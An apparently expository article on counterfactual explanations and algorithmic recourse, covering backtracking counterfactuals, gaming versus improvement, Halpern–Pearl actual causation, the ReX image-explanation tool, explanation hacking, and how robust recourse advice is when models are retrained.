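An intervention is only one way to understand "if her savings had been 8". It sets her savings to 8 from outside and leaves her income at 40, for a total of 72. Another way is to ask how she would have come to have savings of 8. She might have been thriftier, with a personal term of 4 rather than 1, or her income might have been 70, which gives savings of 7 + 1 = 8 and a total of 102.

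von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, gave this second reading a general mathematical form. An interventional counterfactual keeps the background conditions and breaks a causal law. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws and changes the background conditions, preferably by a little. In an example from Pearl, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. What if the first rifleman had not shot? If we intervene on him alone, the second still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, he would not have shot only because the court gave no order, so neither man shoots and the prisoner lives.

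Many different pasts can lead to the same supposed fact, so the method needs a measure of how likely each change in the background is. Suppose that changes follow a bell curve, with small ones more likely than large ones, and that the spread is 10 for income and 2 for the personal term. Then the most likely way for our applicant to have savings of 8 is for both to change, giving an income of 46 and a personal term of 3.4. Different spreads would give a different answer, much as the choice of distance did in the search for the smallest change.

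Lewis had good reason to rule out backtracking, which makes the barometer look like a cause of the storm. But someone who sees a steady barometer is right to conclude that the pressure has probably not fallen. Backtracking suits this kind of diagnostic reasoning, from effects to causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed change, and mostly did not when asked about its effects.

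They accept that advice to act calls for interventions. For understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision, they suggest asking instead how the other decision would most likely have come about. With the same spreads as before, the most likely way for our applicant to have been approved is with an income of about 46.5 and savings of about 6.4. These figures fit the relation between income and savings, whereas an income of 52 with savings of 5 would mean she had saved less than expected from her habits. Backtracking explanations therefore tend to stay close to real cases. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) develops the idea for deep models by looking for small changes to the hidden variables.

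Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge. It depends only on how the background conditions determine the features overall, so it gives the same answers whether income drives savings, savings drive income, or something else drives both, as long as the resulting pattern is the same. This makes the answers easier to obtain but unsuitable as advice, because the effect of a raise on somebody's savings differs among these three cases. Backtracking gives no answer if the supposition contradicts the causal laws.

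### Raising the score or improving the outcome

So far, an action has counted as successful if it changes the decision, whether or not it makes the person more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise her credit score. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement as a response that changes the outcome for the better. Distinguishing gaming from improvement requires a causal model that includes the outcome as well as the features.

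In our example, savings might make repayment more likely because they carry a borrower through a bad month, or they might only be a sign of the careful habits that lead to repayment. In the second case, an applicant who borrows 3 from her brother and puts it in her account gets the loan but is no more likely to repay it. The method from 2020 would recommend this if it were the action that took the least effort. The method correctly computes how an action would change the record, but it still looks for actions that change the lender's decision, whether or not they make repayment more likely.

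*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes such recommendations as advice to fool the predictor. Its method instead looks for the action that takes the least effort and is likely to make the person actually qualified. It also uses causal knowledge to design a decision system that stays accurate for people who have followed the advice, so that those who improve also get accepted. This requires knowing what causes repayment, which is harder to find out than how income affects savings. An applicant who only wants the loan may also prefer to fool the predictor, since that takes less effort.

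### When many people take the advice

Gaming a model can stop working once many people do it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for a programming job. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected applicant could take the degree or publish more often. Taking the degree teaches software engineering, but GitHub activity is only an effect of skill, and free tools can generate it automatically every day. If many applicants use these tools, activity no longer indicates skill. A model retrained on the new data then ignores it and again rejects the applicants who followed the advice to publish more.

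Here the advice itself causes the model to change. König and colleagues call recourse performatively valid if the best possible retrained model still accepts everyone the old model would have accepted after they followed the advice. They prove that, without hidden common causes, this can fail in only two ways. Either the advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, or the decision or the advice depends on such an effect.

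The second way is less obvious. In their example, advice to change a real cause still fails. Applicants differ in a hidden trait, autonomy, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the others only the qualified are. At first, 55% of degree holders are qualified, so the model accepts them all, and it rejects only people with neither a degree nor activity. Everyone it rejects has autonomy below 0.55. If they all get degrees, only those with autonomy above 0.45, about 18% of them, become qualified. Once these new degree holders make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share among active degree holders falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects the whole group, including people who had degrees from the start.

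A method that required improvement to be likely would not have given this advice, since the advice helps fewer than one in five. But the example shows that a lender or employer can't make advice safe merely by restricting it to causes. König and colleagues identify two conditions under which that restriction is enough. One is that the hidden factors are drawn afresh before each decision, as a patient's mood might be. The other is that the equations have a regular form, so that the record contains the same information about the hidden factors before and after the action. Many common equations have this form, including linear ones with added noise.

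They then ran simulations in several artificial settings and one based on real data about college grades, and retrained each model on data in which a third came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, these people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for both ordinary counterfactuals and the causal recourse of 2020. For improvement-focused recourse, it did not change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so that the first two methods would choose the effect. The experiment therefore shows how badly such advice can fail, but it does not measure how often real advice has this fault.

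Avasarala and colleagues model the whole cycle, in which the lender publishes a linear score, each person chooses the changes that bring the greatest gain in score for their cost, and the lender retrains on the result. If a change costs the square of its size, a person puts effort into each feature in proportion to its total effect on the score, including effects through other features. In our example, with income raising savings by a tenth and equal costs for both, that means 1.4 units of income for every 4 of savings. A score is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same score again. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable score if people do not respond too strongly. In their tests on credit data, taking causal effects into account reduced the incentive to game the system. But they assume that the lender knows the causal graph, and the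 results of Li and colleagues suggest that this is a strong assumption.

### Explaining the model alone

All these difficulties concern people who want to act. Artelt and colleagues note that the basic, non-causal definition of a counterfactual is still very popular in practice, and that the causal model is often unknown. The basic definition is convenient, and it also suits an explanation that is meant to cover only the lender's program. Anyone who submits a record to the program can choose income and savings separately, so the explanation should vary them separately too.

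Suppose an applicant suspects that the system uses her race against her. If we change only the race entry, we find out whether the program responds to that entry for a record like hers. If we also change her income and postcode to what they might have been had she grown up as a member of another race, we are studying society and the program together. The second test may address the more important question, but a changed decision would not show that the program uses race.

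Karimi and colleagues agree that ordinary counterfactuals are useful for auditing a model, including for fairness, and for finding errors in a person's data. But they object to using these counterfactuals as recommendations, and would rather call them contrastive explanations. This narrower objection seems right, because Wachter and colleagues offer their counterfactuals as a guide to getting a better decision while disclaiming any causal knowledge of the world.

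A lender without a causal model can still make an applicant a useful promise if it specifies the values her record must contain rather than the actions she should take. "We will approve you if you come back with an income of 52 and savings of 5" is true however income affects savings, as long as the lender keeps its formula. The lender could add that she needs four thousand more in income for every thousand less in savings. She would still have to work out how a new job would affect her savings, but she may well know more about that than the lender does.

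## Which factors actually caused a particular decision?

Recourse concerns what a person should do next, whereas someone who disputes a decision or investigates an accident wants to know which of the factors present caused an outcome that has already happened. Philosophers call this actual causation, to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The obvious way to find an actual cause is the but-for test, but it fails in some cases, as a bank's fraud checks illustrate.

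Suppose a bank blocks a card payment if the location is foreign or the amount is unusual. A customer on holiday abroad tries to buy an expensive watch, so both conditions hold, and the bank blocks the payment. Changing only the location or only the amount would not have prevented the block, so by the but-for test neither factor caused it. This is called overdetermination, where several factors are present and each would have been enough on its own.

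If the bank instead checks the amount only when the location check passes, the same payment fails on location and the system never checks the amount. The but-for test again finds no cause, because a payment from home would have failed the amount check. Yet most people would say that the location caused the block and the amount had nothing to do with it. This is preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. In the standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have.

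These two systems, the parallel system and the sequential system, block exactly the same payments, so someone who can only submit payments and see the results cannot tell them apart. To say that the amount mattered in one but not the other, a person has to know something about how they work inside.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, allow the but-for test to be applied under altered circumstances. A factor caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would have depended on the factor in some suitable variation of the actual case. If the amount had been ordinary, the parallel system would have blocked a foreign payment and accepted a domestic one, so the location is a cause. The amount is also a cause by the same argument.

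Without further limits, this would also make the amount a cause in the sequential system, since the amount would have decided the matter if the location had been domestic. The variation must therefore leave intact the process that really led to the outcome, and the model needs variables for that process:

- location alarm = foreign location
- amount alarm = unusual amount and no location alarm
- blocked = location alarm or amount alarm

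The amount alarm was off in the actual case. To count as a cause, the unusual amount must still lead to a block in the varied case, even if we reset variables on its own path to their actual values. When the location is domestic and the amount alarm is reset to off, the payment goes through, so the amount fails this test. The location passes it.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced this condition with a simpler one: we may hold other variables at the values they actually had, but may not give them new ones. Under the modified definition, a set of variables X with actual values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

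1. X = x and φ both occurred.
2. For some other values x′ and some set W of other variables (possibly empty), φ would not have occurred if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values w.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

which means that in model M, with background conditions u, those settings make φ false. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. The older definition allows any values w′ for W, and therefore needs a further condition:

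(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z] φ

This must hold for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of the remaining variables, whose actual values are z. The requirement about subsets of W dates from 2005. A 2001 version lacked it and gave the strange result that, in a story where A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner dead, A's loading the gun is a cause of death.

In the sequential system, the location is a cause under both definitions and the amount is not. Under the modified definition, if we hold the amount alarm off and make the location domestic, the payment goes through, but changing the amount does not change the outcome, whichever variables we hold fixed.

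The two definitions differ on the parallel system. While the amount stays unusual, changing the location has no effect, and vice versa. The payment is released only if both change. Under the modified definition, the pair is therefore the cause and each factor is only part of it, whereas under the older definition each factor is a cause by itself. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his modified definition. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adopts the convention that part of a cause is a cause, which removes the disagreement in this case.

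The convention doesn't remove it everywhere. Suppose candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Under the older definition, B's two voters are causes of A's victory. This is because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, the count would have been 9 for A, 2 for B and 8 for C, and one of B's voters could then have forced a tie by also choosing C. The modified definition rules this out because nobody actually voted for C.

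Both definitions also depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose the parallel system first picks a reason code ("location only", "amount only" or "both") and blocks any payment that has a code. We can then keep the first two codes off, as they actually were, and make the location domestic. The code "both" no longer applies, so the payment goes through. The same test works for the amount, so each factor is now a full cause under the modified definition. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it. Halpern and Pearl also think that people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model is better. That is reasonable advice for a court, but an outsider who cannot see inside the system has little basis for such an argument.

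### Sufficient sets, necessary sets and responsibility

Two simpler kinds of explanation require only the system's inputs and outputs. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of factors that reproduces the decision when all other factors are neutral. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of factors whose removal from the actual case changes the decision. A set is minimal if no factor can be dropped from it, so one decision can have several minimal sets of different sizes. For the payment, removing a factor means making the location domestic or the amount ordinary. The foreign location and the unusual amount are each a sufficient explanation, and the only necessary explanation is the two together.

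Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat causation as a matter of degree. If N other changes are needed before the outcome depends on a factor, that factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In simple cases like these, the degree equals one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the factor. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that these degrees do not behave like probabilities. In the 11–0 election, for example, they add up to almost 2.

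In the parallel system, the location and the amount each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Calculating from inputs and outputs alone gives the same numbers for the sequential system, although that system never checked the amount. If the model also includes the alarms, the amount's degree of responsibility drops to 0.

The location's degree is then either 1 or 1/2. It is 1 if we may suppose that the location is domestic and the amount alarm stays off, because the alarm was in fact off and nothing else has to change. But then the amount check would have to malfunction by not reacting to an unusual amount. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller exclude such a malfunction as unreasonable. If it is excluded, the amount must be changed to an ordinary one first, and the degree is 1/2.

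| | Parallel system | Sequential system |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | none | none |
| Cause, older definition | location; amount | location |
| Cause, modified definition | the pair | location |
| Sufficient explanations | location; amount | location; amount |
| Necessary explanation | the pair | the pair |
| Responsibility, inputs and outputs only | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Responsibility, alarms included | 1/2 each | location 1 or 1/2; amount 0 |

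Responsibility in this sense differs from moral responsibility because it ignores intentions and what else the agent could have done. It also ignores what the agent knew, so Chockler and Halpern add a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

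### From payments to pictures

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the theory to programs that label pictures. The factors are pixels and the outcome is the label. An explanation of the label "cat" is a set of pixels that produces this label throughout a chosen range of images and contains at least one pixel belonging to an actual cause of the label. Few sets meet both conditions without exception. Chockler and Halpern therefore attach two probabilities to an explanation, α for how often the condition about causes holds and β for how often the pixels are enough to produce the label.

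The label of an image is often overdetermined. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. A 2021 definition by Mothilal and others required some part of the explanation to be a complete cause by itself in every image, so only the ears, nose, tail and hind paws together would explain the label. Chockler and Halpern consider this unreasonable and compare it to an election in which one vote is enough to win and three people vote for the winner. Under their own definition each vote explains the victory, but under the 2021 definition only the three votes together do.

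The choice of which range of images to consider matters most when the label means that something is absent. Brain tumors are so rare that nearly every scan containing a given pixel value has the label "no tumor", so a single pixel could count as an excellent explanation. Chockler and Halpern suggest taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor, and requiring both α and β to be very close to 1, so that the explanation has to cover all the likely tumor sites. They add that no existing tool could produce such explanations, because the tools begin by ranking pixels, and no pixel stands out in a scan without a tumor.

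### How ReX finds a small region

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, put part of this theory into a tool called ReX. It looks for a sufficient explanation, meaning a small set of pixels that keeps the original label when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. Testing every set is out of the question, since the number of sets doubles with each added pixel, so ReX approximates:

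1. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination, with the remaining rectangles masked.
2. It scores each rectangle by its approximate responsibility. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1, and two that are needed together get 1/2 each.
3. It cuts the important rectangles into four again and repeats the process, down to pieces of fewer than ten pixels. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one visible while cutting up the other.
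4. It does all this from 20 random starting cuts and averages the scores for each pixel.
5. It starts again from a fully masked image and uncovers pixels, highest score first, until the original label returns.

The random restarts are needed because a single cut can be uninformative. If the object is exactly in the middle, all four rectangles may be equally important. For a photograph of a bus with a person in front of it, one run gave only a crude map, but after 100 runs the highest scores were around the rear tire, which was enough by itself for the label "bus".

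Chockler, Kelly and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on three image classifiers and four collections of pictures. Grad-CAM reads the network's internal layers. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the picture, RISE averages over many random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates how much each part of the picture contributes. The table gives the average size of the region, as a percentage of the image, that each method needed to keep the label on pictures from the ImageNet collection:

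| Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX found the smallest regions on all four collections. But the other methods rank pixels without looking for a minimal region, so the researchers applied ReX's final step to those rankings. The test therefore measures what ReX was built to do. Another common test uncovers pixels in ranked order and records how fast the classifier's confidence rises. On every collection, LIME beat ReX for the ViT classifier, but ReX was ahead for ResNet50. When the researchers pasted black patches onto pictures, 96% to 97% of ReX's region lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. ReX took about six seconds per picture, and Grad-CAM took about four.

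A third test masks pixels in ranked order and gives a higher score the faster the model's confidence falls. ReX tends to do badly on this test, and its developers reject it. They give the example of a starfish picture with four separate regions, each enough for the label. An accurate ranking includes all four, so confidence stays high until all of them are masked, just as the bank still blocks the payment after one of its two reasons is removed. This is a good argument about overdetermined pictures, though rejecting the test also favours ReX.

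A small region can also be sufficient for the right label but with very low confidence. In one image in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, the confidence from the sufficient region was only 0.04. This is possible because a classifier with many labels can rank one first even when its confidence score is close to zero.

### What stands in for a removed factor

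Every definition that removes factors needs a neutral value to put in their place. For the payment, a domestic location and an ordinary amount are natural choices. The lending example has no such obvious choice. Our applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 5, fell short of the required total of 72, and the sufficient explanation of her refusal depends on what we treat as neutral:

| Neutral income | Neutral savings | Sufficient explanation of the refusal |
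|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | income and savings together |
| 50 | 6 | income alone; savings alone |
| 0 | 0 | the empty set |

When the neutral values are zeros, the lender refuses even a record made up entirely of zeros, so nothing about the applicant is needed to reproduce the refusal. The same happens in ReX if the classifier gives a fully masked picture the original label.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives black as the neutral value for pixels, since it stands for no color. The paper itself studies crashes of simulated cars, where the neutral value is the absence of an obstacle. That choice is much easier to defend than black pixels, because a road without the obstacle is an ordinary road, while a black rectangle in a picture of a black cat may look like part of the cat.

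These methods also assume that changing one input leaves the others alone. The ReX paper argues that this is literally true of pixels. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated because they show the same object, but covering one does not alter the next. Chockler and Halpern were less sure in their paper on image classifiers, although Chockler co-wrote both. They imagine two pixels coupled so that switching on the first switches off the second, and say that good explanations will have to account for such connections. As with the lender's program, treating the inputs as separate seems right for explaining the classifier alone, but not for explaining why the picture looked as it did.

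### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl also defined probabilistic versions of necessity and sufficiency, which apply to groups of cases. The probability of necessity looks at cases in which the factor and the outcome both occurred, and gives the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. The probability of sufficiency looks at cases in which neither occurred, and gives the chance that adding the factor would have produced the outcome. If Y with a subscript stands for the outcome under an intervention on X, these are

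PN = P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = y′ | X = x, Y = y)

PS = P(Y<sub>x</sub> = y | X = x′, Y = y′)

Suppose that out of 1,000 payments, 80 are only foreign, 100 are only unusual in amount, 20 are both, and 800 are neither. The bank blocks all 100 foreign payments, and 80 of them would have gone through if they had been made from home, so the foreign location has a probability of necessity of 0.8. Its probability of sufficiency is 1, because the bank would have blocked any of the 800 accepted payments if it had come from abroad. Both figures are the same for the parallel and sequential systems.

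Halpern and Pearl note that necessity in this sense is related to actual causation but different from it. For example, the payment by the customer with the watch is one of the 20 with both features, and for those the probability that a domestic location would have saved the payment is 0. The figure of 0.8 helps a bank see how its rule treats foreign payments in general, but it doesn't show whether the foreign location caused the decision on her payment. LEWIS, a 2021 system by Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, bases its explanations of black boxes on probabilities of this kind.

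### Explanations that people can act on

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) objects that most of these methods are based only on the machine-learning model. He wants explanations that remain true when people act on them, so he assumes a complete causal model of the world the system makes predictions about. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income.

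Beckers distinguishes several strengths of sufficiency. Factors are weakly sufficient if setting them guarantees the outcome as long as nobody interferes with anything else. He says LEWIS uses the probabilistic form of this idea. Factors are directly sufficient if setting them guarantees the outcome whatever anyone does to the other variables. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan, while an income of 50,000 with a deposit of 25,000 is only weakly sufficient. That income and deposit normally lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. But an applicant who hears that her income and deposit are enough may feel free to spend 20,000 of her savings, which lowers her total to 150,000, and the bank then refuses her.

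Beckers's solution is strong sufficiency, which adds to the explanation a list of variables that nobody may interfere with. The applicant would learn that her income and deposit are enough as long as she leaves her savings alone. The factors and the listed variables together must fix the outcome, and the factors must also determine every variable on the list. He then describes an actual cause, roughly, as a factor in a good sufficient explanation, where at least one other value of that factor would not have made the explanation better.

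Strong sufficiency also works well for the sequential payment system. A foreign location triggers the location alarm, which blocks the payment regardless of the amount alarm, so the location is strongly sufficient. An unusual amount also always leads to a block, but it doesn't determine which alarm causes the block, so it is only weakly sufficient. Beckers proves that such distinctions disappear if the model contains only inputs and an output, and no input affects another. Most black-box tools make both assumptions. His own definitions avoid the problem, but they require a causal model, which he admits is notoriously hard to obtain.

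### Where the measures disagree

Researchers also use the word "responsibility" for two measures that can rank factors in opposite ways. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues define it for ReX by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains the factor, and call it sufficient responsibility. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, use the smallest necessary one, as this section has done so far. Compare the bank's rule with a stricter one that blocks a payment only if the location is foreign and the amount is unusual:

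| Rule for blocking | Each factor's degree, from sufficient sets | Each factor's degree, from necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign or unusual | 1 | 1/2 |
| Foreign and unusual | 1/2 | 1 |

Yaacov and colleagues say that their choice is mostly practical, because crashes are rare in their simulations and this makes necessary sets easier to estimate. ReX is not entirely consistent either. Its developers define responsibility by sufficient sets, but the formula in their algorithm counts how many other regions ReX must mask before masking a given region changes the label, which is closer to a definition by necessary sets.

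The definitions also differ on scores that add up several factors, as credit scores often do. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms and the other with 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition, since the fish die whatever the smaller one does. Under the older definition, whether the smaller company is also a cause depends on how much the larger one could have dumped instead. It is a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if it could only have dumped 100 or nothing.

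The necessary explanation is the most useful of these for the customer with the blocked payment. If she proves that she was at home, the bank will still block the payment under either system, and the necessary explanation shows that she must also clear up the amount. A sufficient explanation that mentions only the foreign location would be true, but it would leave her unprepared for the second refusal. To find out which check actually stopped her payment, she would need the bank's record of what its system did.

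## Can a correct counterfactual still mislead?

Like the bank's explanation of the blocked payment, a counterfactual can be true and still leave out something important. Our loan applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 5, would have got the loan with an income of 52. She would also have got it with savings of 8, or with an income of 44 and savings of 7. All three statements are true of the lender's system, but the first suggests that she was refused because of her income, and the second that she was refused because of her savings.

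### Choosing among true statements

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the explanations ten counterfactual algorithms produce for one applicant in an Australian credit data set and finds that they vary widely. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that such disagreement arises particularly when the methods optimize different measures of quality.

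A company can mislead people without saying anything false. A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and the company can search for one that leaves out what it doesn't want to discuss. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different statistical analyses until they get a publishable result. The company can also give the applicant and the regulator different counterfactuals.

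Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. Suppose age weighed most in the decision. The statement about debt and income is true and may be useful, but someone who hears only that will probably start paying off debts instead of asking whether the bank should hold age against its customers. This can happen even if the bank has no bad intentions, because a method that returns only changes a person can make, as many researchers recommend, will never mention age. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this kind of explanation to one given by a landlord whose building burned because it broke the fire rules. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no books or furniture along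 the walls and had installed fountains there.

The lender also chooses which better outcome the explanation describes. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a lender sets an interest rate as well as approving or refusing. An applicant who learns that a higher income would get her a loan may not realize that the loan would be expensive, and that she would have to reduce her debt to get a cheaper one. The lender could base its explanation on the rate it thinks suits her, or on the one that earns it the most.

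One response is to give people several counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues think will often be more informative than the closest one alone. This helps, but a lender could still choose several that suit it. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to register their method and its assumptions in advance and keep to it, even when the result is unwelcome. Registration seems the most practical option, because an auditor can rerun the registered method and compare the results. The auditor would still need to check the settings, since a lender could register a method that never changes the applicant's age in its counterfactuals.

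### What the statement leaves out

According to Barocas and colleagues, the usefulness of counterfactual explanations depends on easily overlooked assumptions. The explanations ignore causal links between features and compare features only by their spread in the data. They also treat the decision as separate from the rest of a person's life, so an explanation might recommend more years with the same employer to someone who needs to change jobs for better health insurance.

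People who receive a counterfactual explanation also tend to assume that moving further in the recommended direction never hurts. A model might have learned that people with two to four years in a job are good borrowers and those with five or more are not. An applicant who is told she needs two years, and waits for five to be safe, would then be refused again. With some models, making only part of the recommended change is also worse than making no change.

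A counterfactual can also do harm by leaving out the features that must stay the same. Suppose a lender tells a woman to earn more and owe less. She moves to a better-paid job, not knowing that the model also considers her years with her current employer, and the lender refuses her again. The lender could prevent this by listing the values she must keep, but with hundreds of features the list would be too long to be useful.

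A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. The lender could instead let her try out changes in an interactive tool, so that she can use what she knows about her life without revealing it.

Enough answers from such tools reveal the model. If our applicant knows that the lender adds up income and some multiple of savings, and learns that she would have just qualified with an income of 52 or with savings of 8, she can work out the rest. An extra 12 of income has the same effect as an extra 3 of savings, so savings count four times as much, and the threshold is 52 + 4 × 5 = 72. Real models take many more queries, but the principle is the same, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that recipients could steal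 a proprietary model or game it. Explanations can also leak training data. Some methods, such as FACE, return real records, so an explanation may contain another customer's details. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites research on attacks that link explanations to particular people or use them to infer whether someone's record was in the training data. A lender can reduce these risks by using artificial records and limiting the number of queries, but limiting queries also restricts what an honest applicant can learn.

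### When the model changes

Advice takes time to follow, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose our applicant raises her income to 52, but the new model multiplies savings by 3.5 instead of 4. Her total is now 52 + 17.5 = 69.5, and the lender refuses her, even though the original statement was correct and she did what it suggested.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to measure how often this happens. They trained a model on one data set, generated counterfactuals for the people it turned down, trained the same kind of model on a second data set, and counted how many counterfactuals the new model rejected. The first pair of data sets contained bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, the second contained school grades from Jordan and Kuwait, and the third was a German credit data set before and after somebody corrected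 it. These are the percentages of counterfactuals from the Wachter method that failed:

| Model | Bail, two years later | Schools, another country | Credit, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3 | 66.0 | 3.9 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 76.5 | 36.8 |
| Boosted trees | 0.5 | 57.1 | 23.7 |
| Small neural network | 91.4 | 50.0 | none found |
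| Larger neural network | 0.1 | 30.3 | 0 |

Accuracy does not predict these failures. The logistic regression for bail was 94% accurate before retraining and 95% after, yet nearly all of its advice failed. Causal recourse can fail too. On the credit data, none of its advice failed under logistic regression, but 96% did under a random forest. The school test is harsher than anything a lender would normally do, since it replaces the whole data set with one from another country. Each set also has fewer than 130 students. The bail test is closer to an ordinary update, but its results range from almost no failures to complete failure, so no single figure can describe how often advice stops working.

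Rawal and colleagues also argue that cheap advice is the most fragile, because the search for the smallest change ends close to the decision boundary. Suppose that counterfactuals land past the boundary of a linear model by varying distances, with an exponential distribution and an average of 1/ρ. If the boundary then moves a distance δ against the applicants, the share of counterfactuals that fail is

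1 − e<sup>−ρδ</sup>

With an average margin of 2 points, 39% of the advice would fail if the threshold rose by 1 point, and 63% would fail if it rose by 2. These figures use an exponential distribution, which depends on the assumption that the search is equally likely to stop at every step. A good optimizer would stop almost exactly at the boundary, so nearly all its advice would fail after even a small rise in the threshold.

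A model can also change without any new data. Developers start training a neural network from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different networks that are about equally accurate. Researchers call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that counterfactuals from one model in such a set often fail on the others. In *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), only half of the Wachter method's counterfactuals for a breast cancer data set remained valid after a change of starting weights. Yet the networks trained in this way all had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of about 97% to 99%.

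The lender's choice of model was arbitrary, though an applicant might conclude that her explanation was arbitrary instead. The explanation correctly describes the model that refused her. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that applicants may have grounds to question the decision itself if one model refuses them and an equally accurate one would approve them. A counterfactual from the first model alone would not show her that the second exists.

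### Robust advice and its price

Some methods look for counterfactuals that are likely to survive such changes. RobX makes many small random changes to a candidate and checks that the current model's approval scores stay high. If they don't, RobX moves the candidate toward a real record that passes the check. BetaRCE, in the configuration that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested, uses 32 versions of the model trained on resampled data. It accepts a candidate only if their decisions give 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models would approve it. RNCE and APΔS guard against small changes to a network's weights. RNCE proves that the counterfactual survives every change within a set range, while APΔS tests a random sample of changes.

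Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods with the Wachter method and with choosing a nearby approved record. They generated each counterfactual once and tested it on 200 altered networks, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included new starting weights, added or deleted data, flipped labels, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights. The table gives some of their results for home-equity credit. The distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's median absolute deviation.

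| Method | Still valid after a change (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 52.1 | 0.435 |
| Nearby approved record | 83.1 | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 94.7 | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8 | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2 | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0 | 0.959 |
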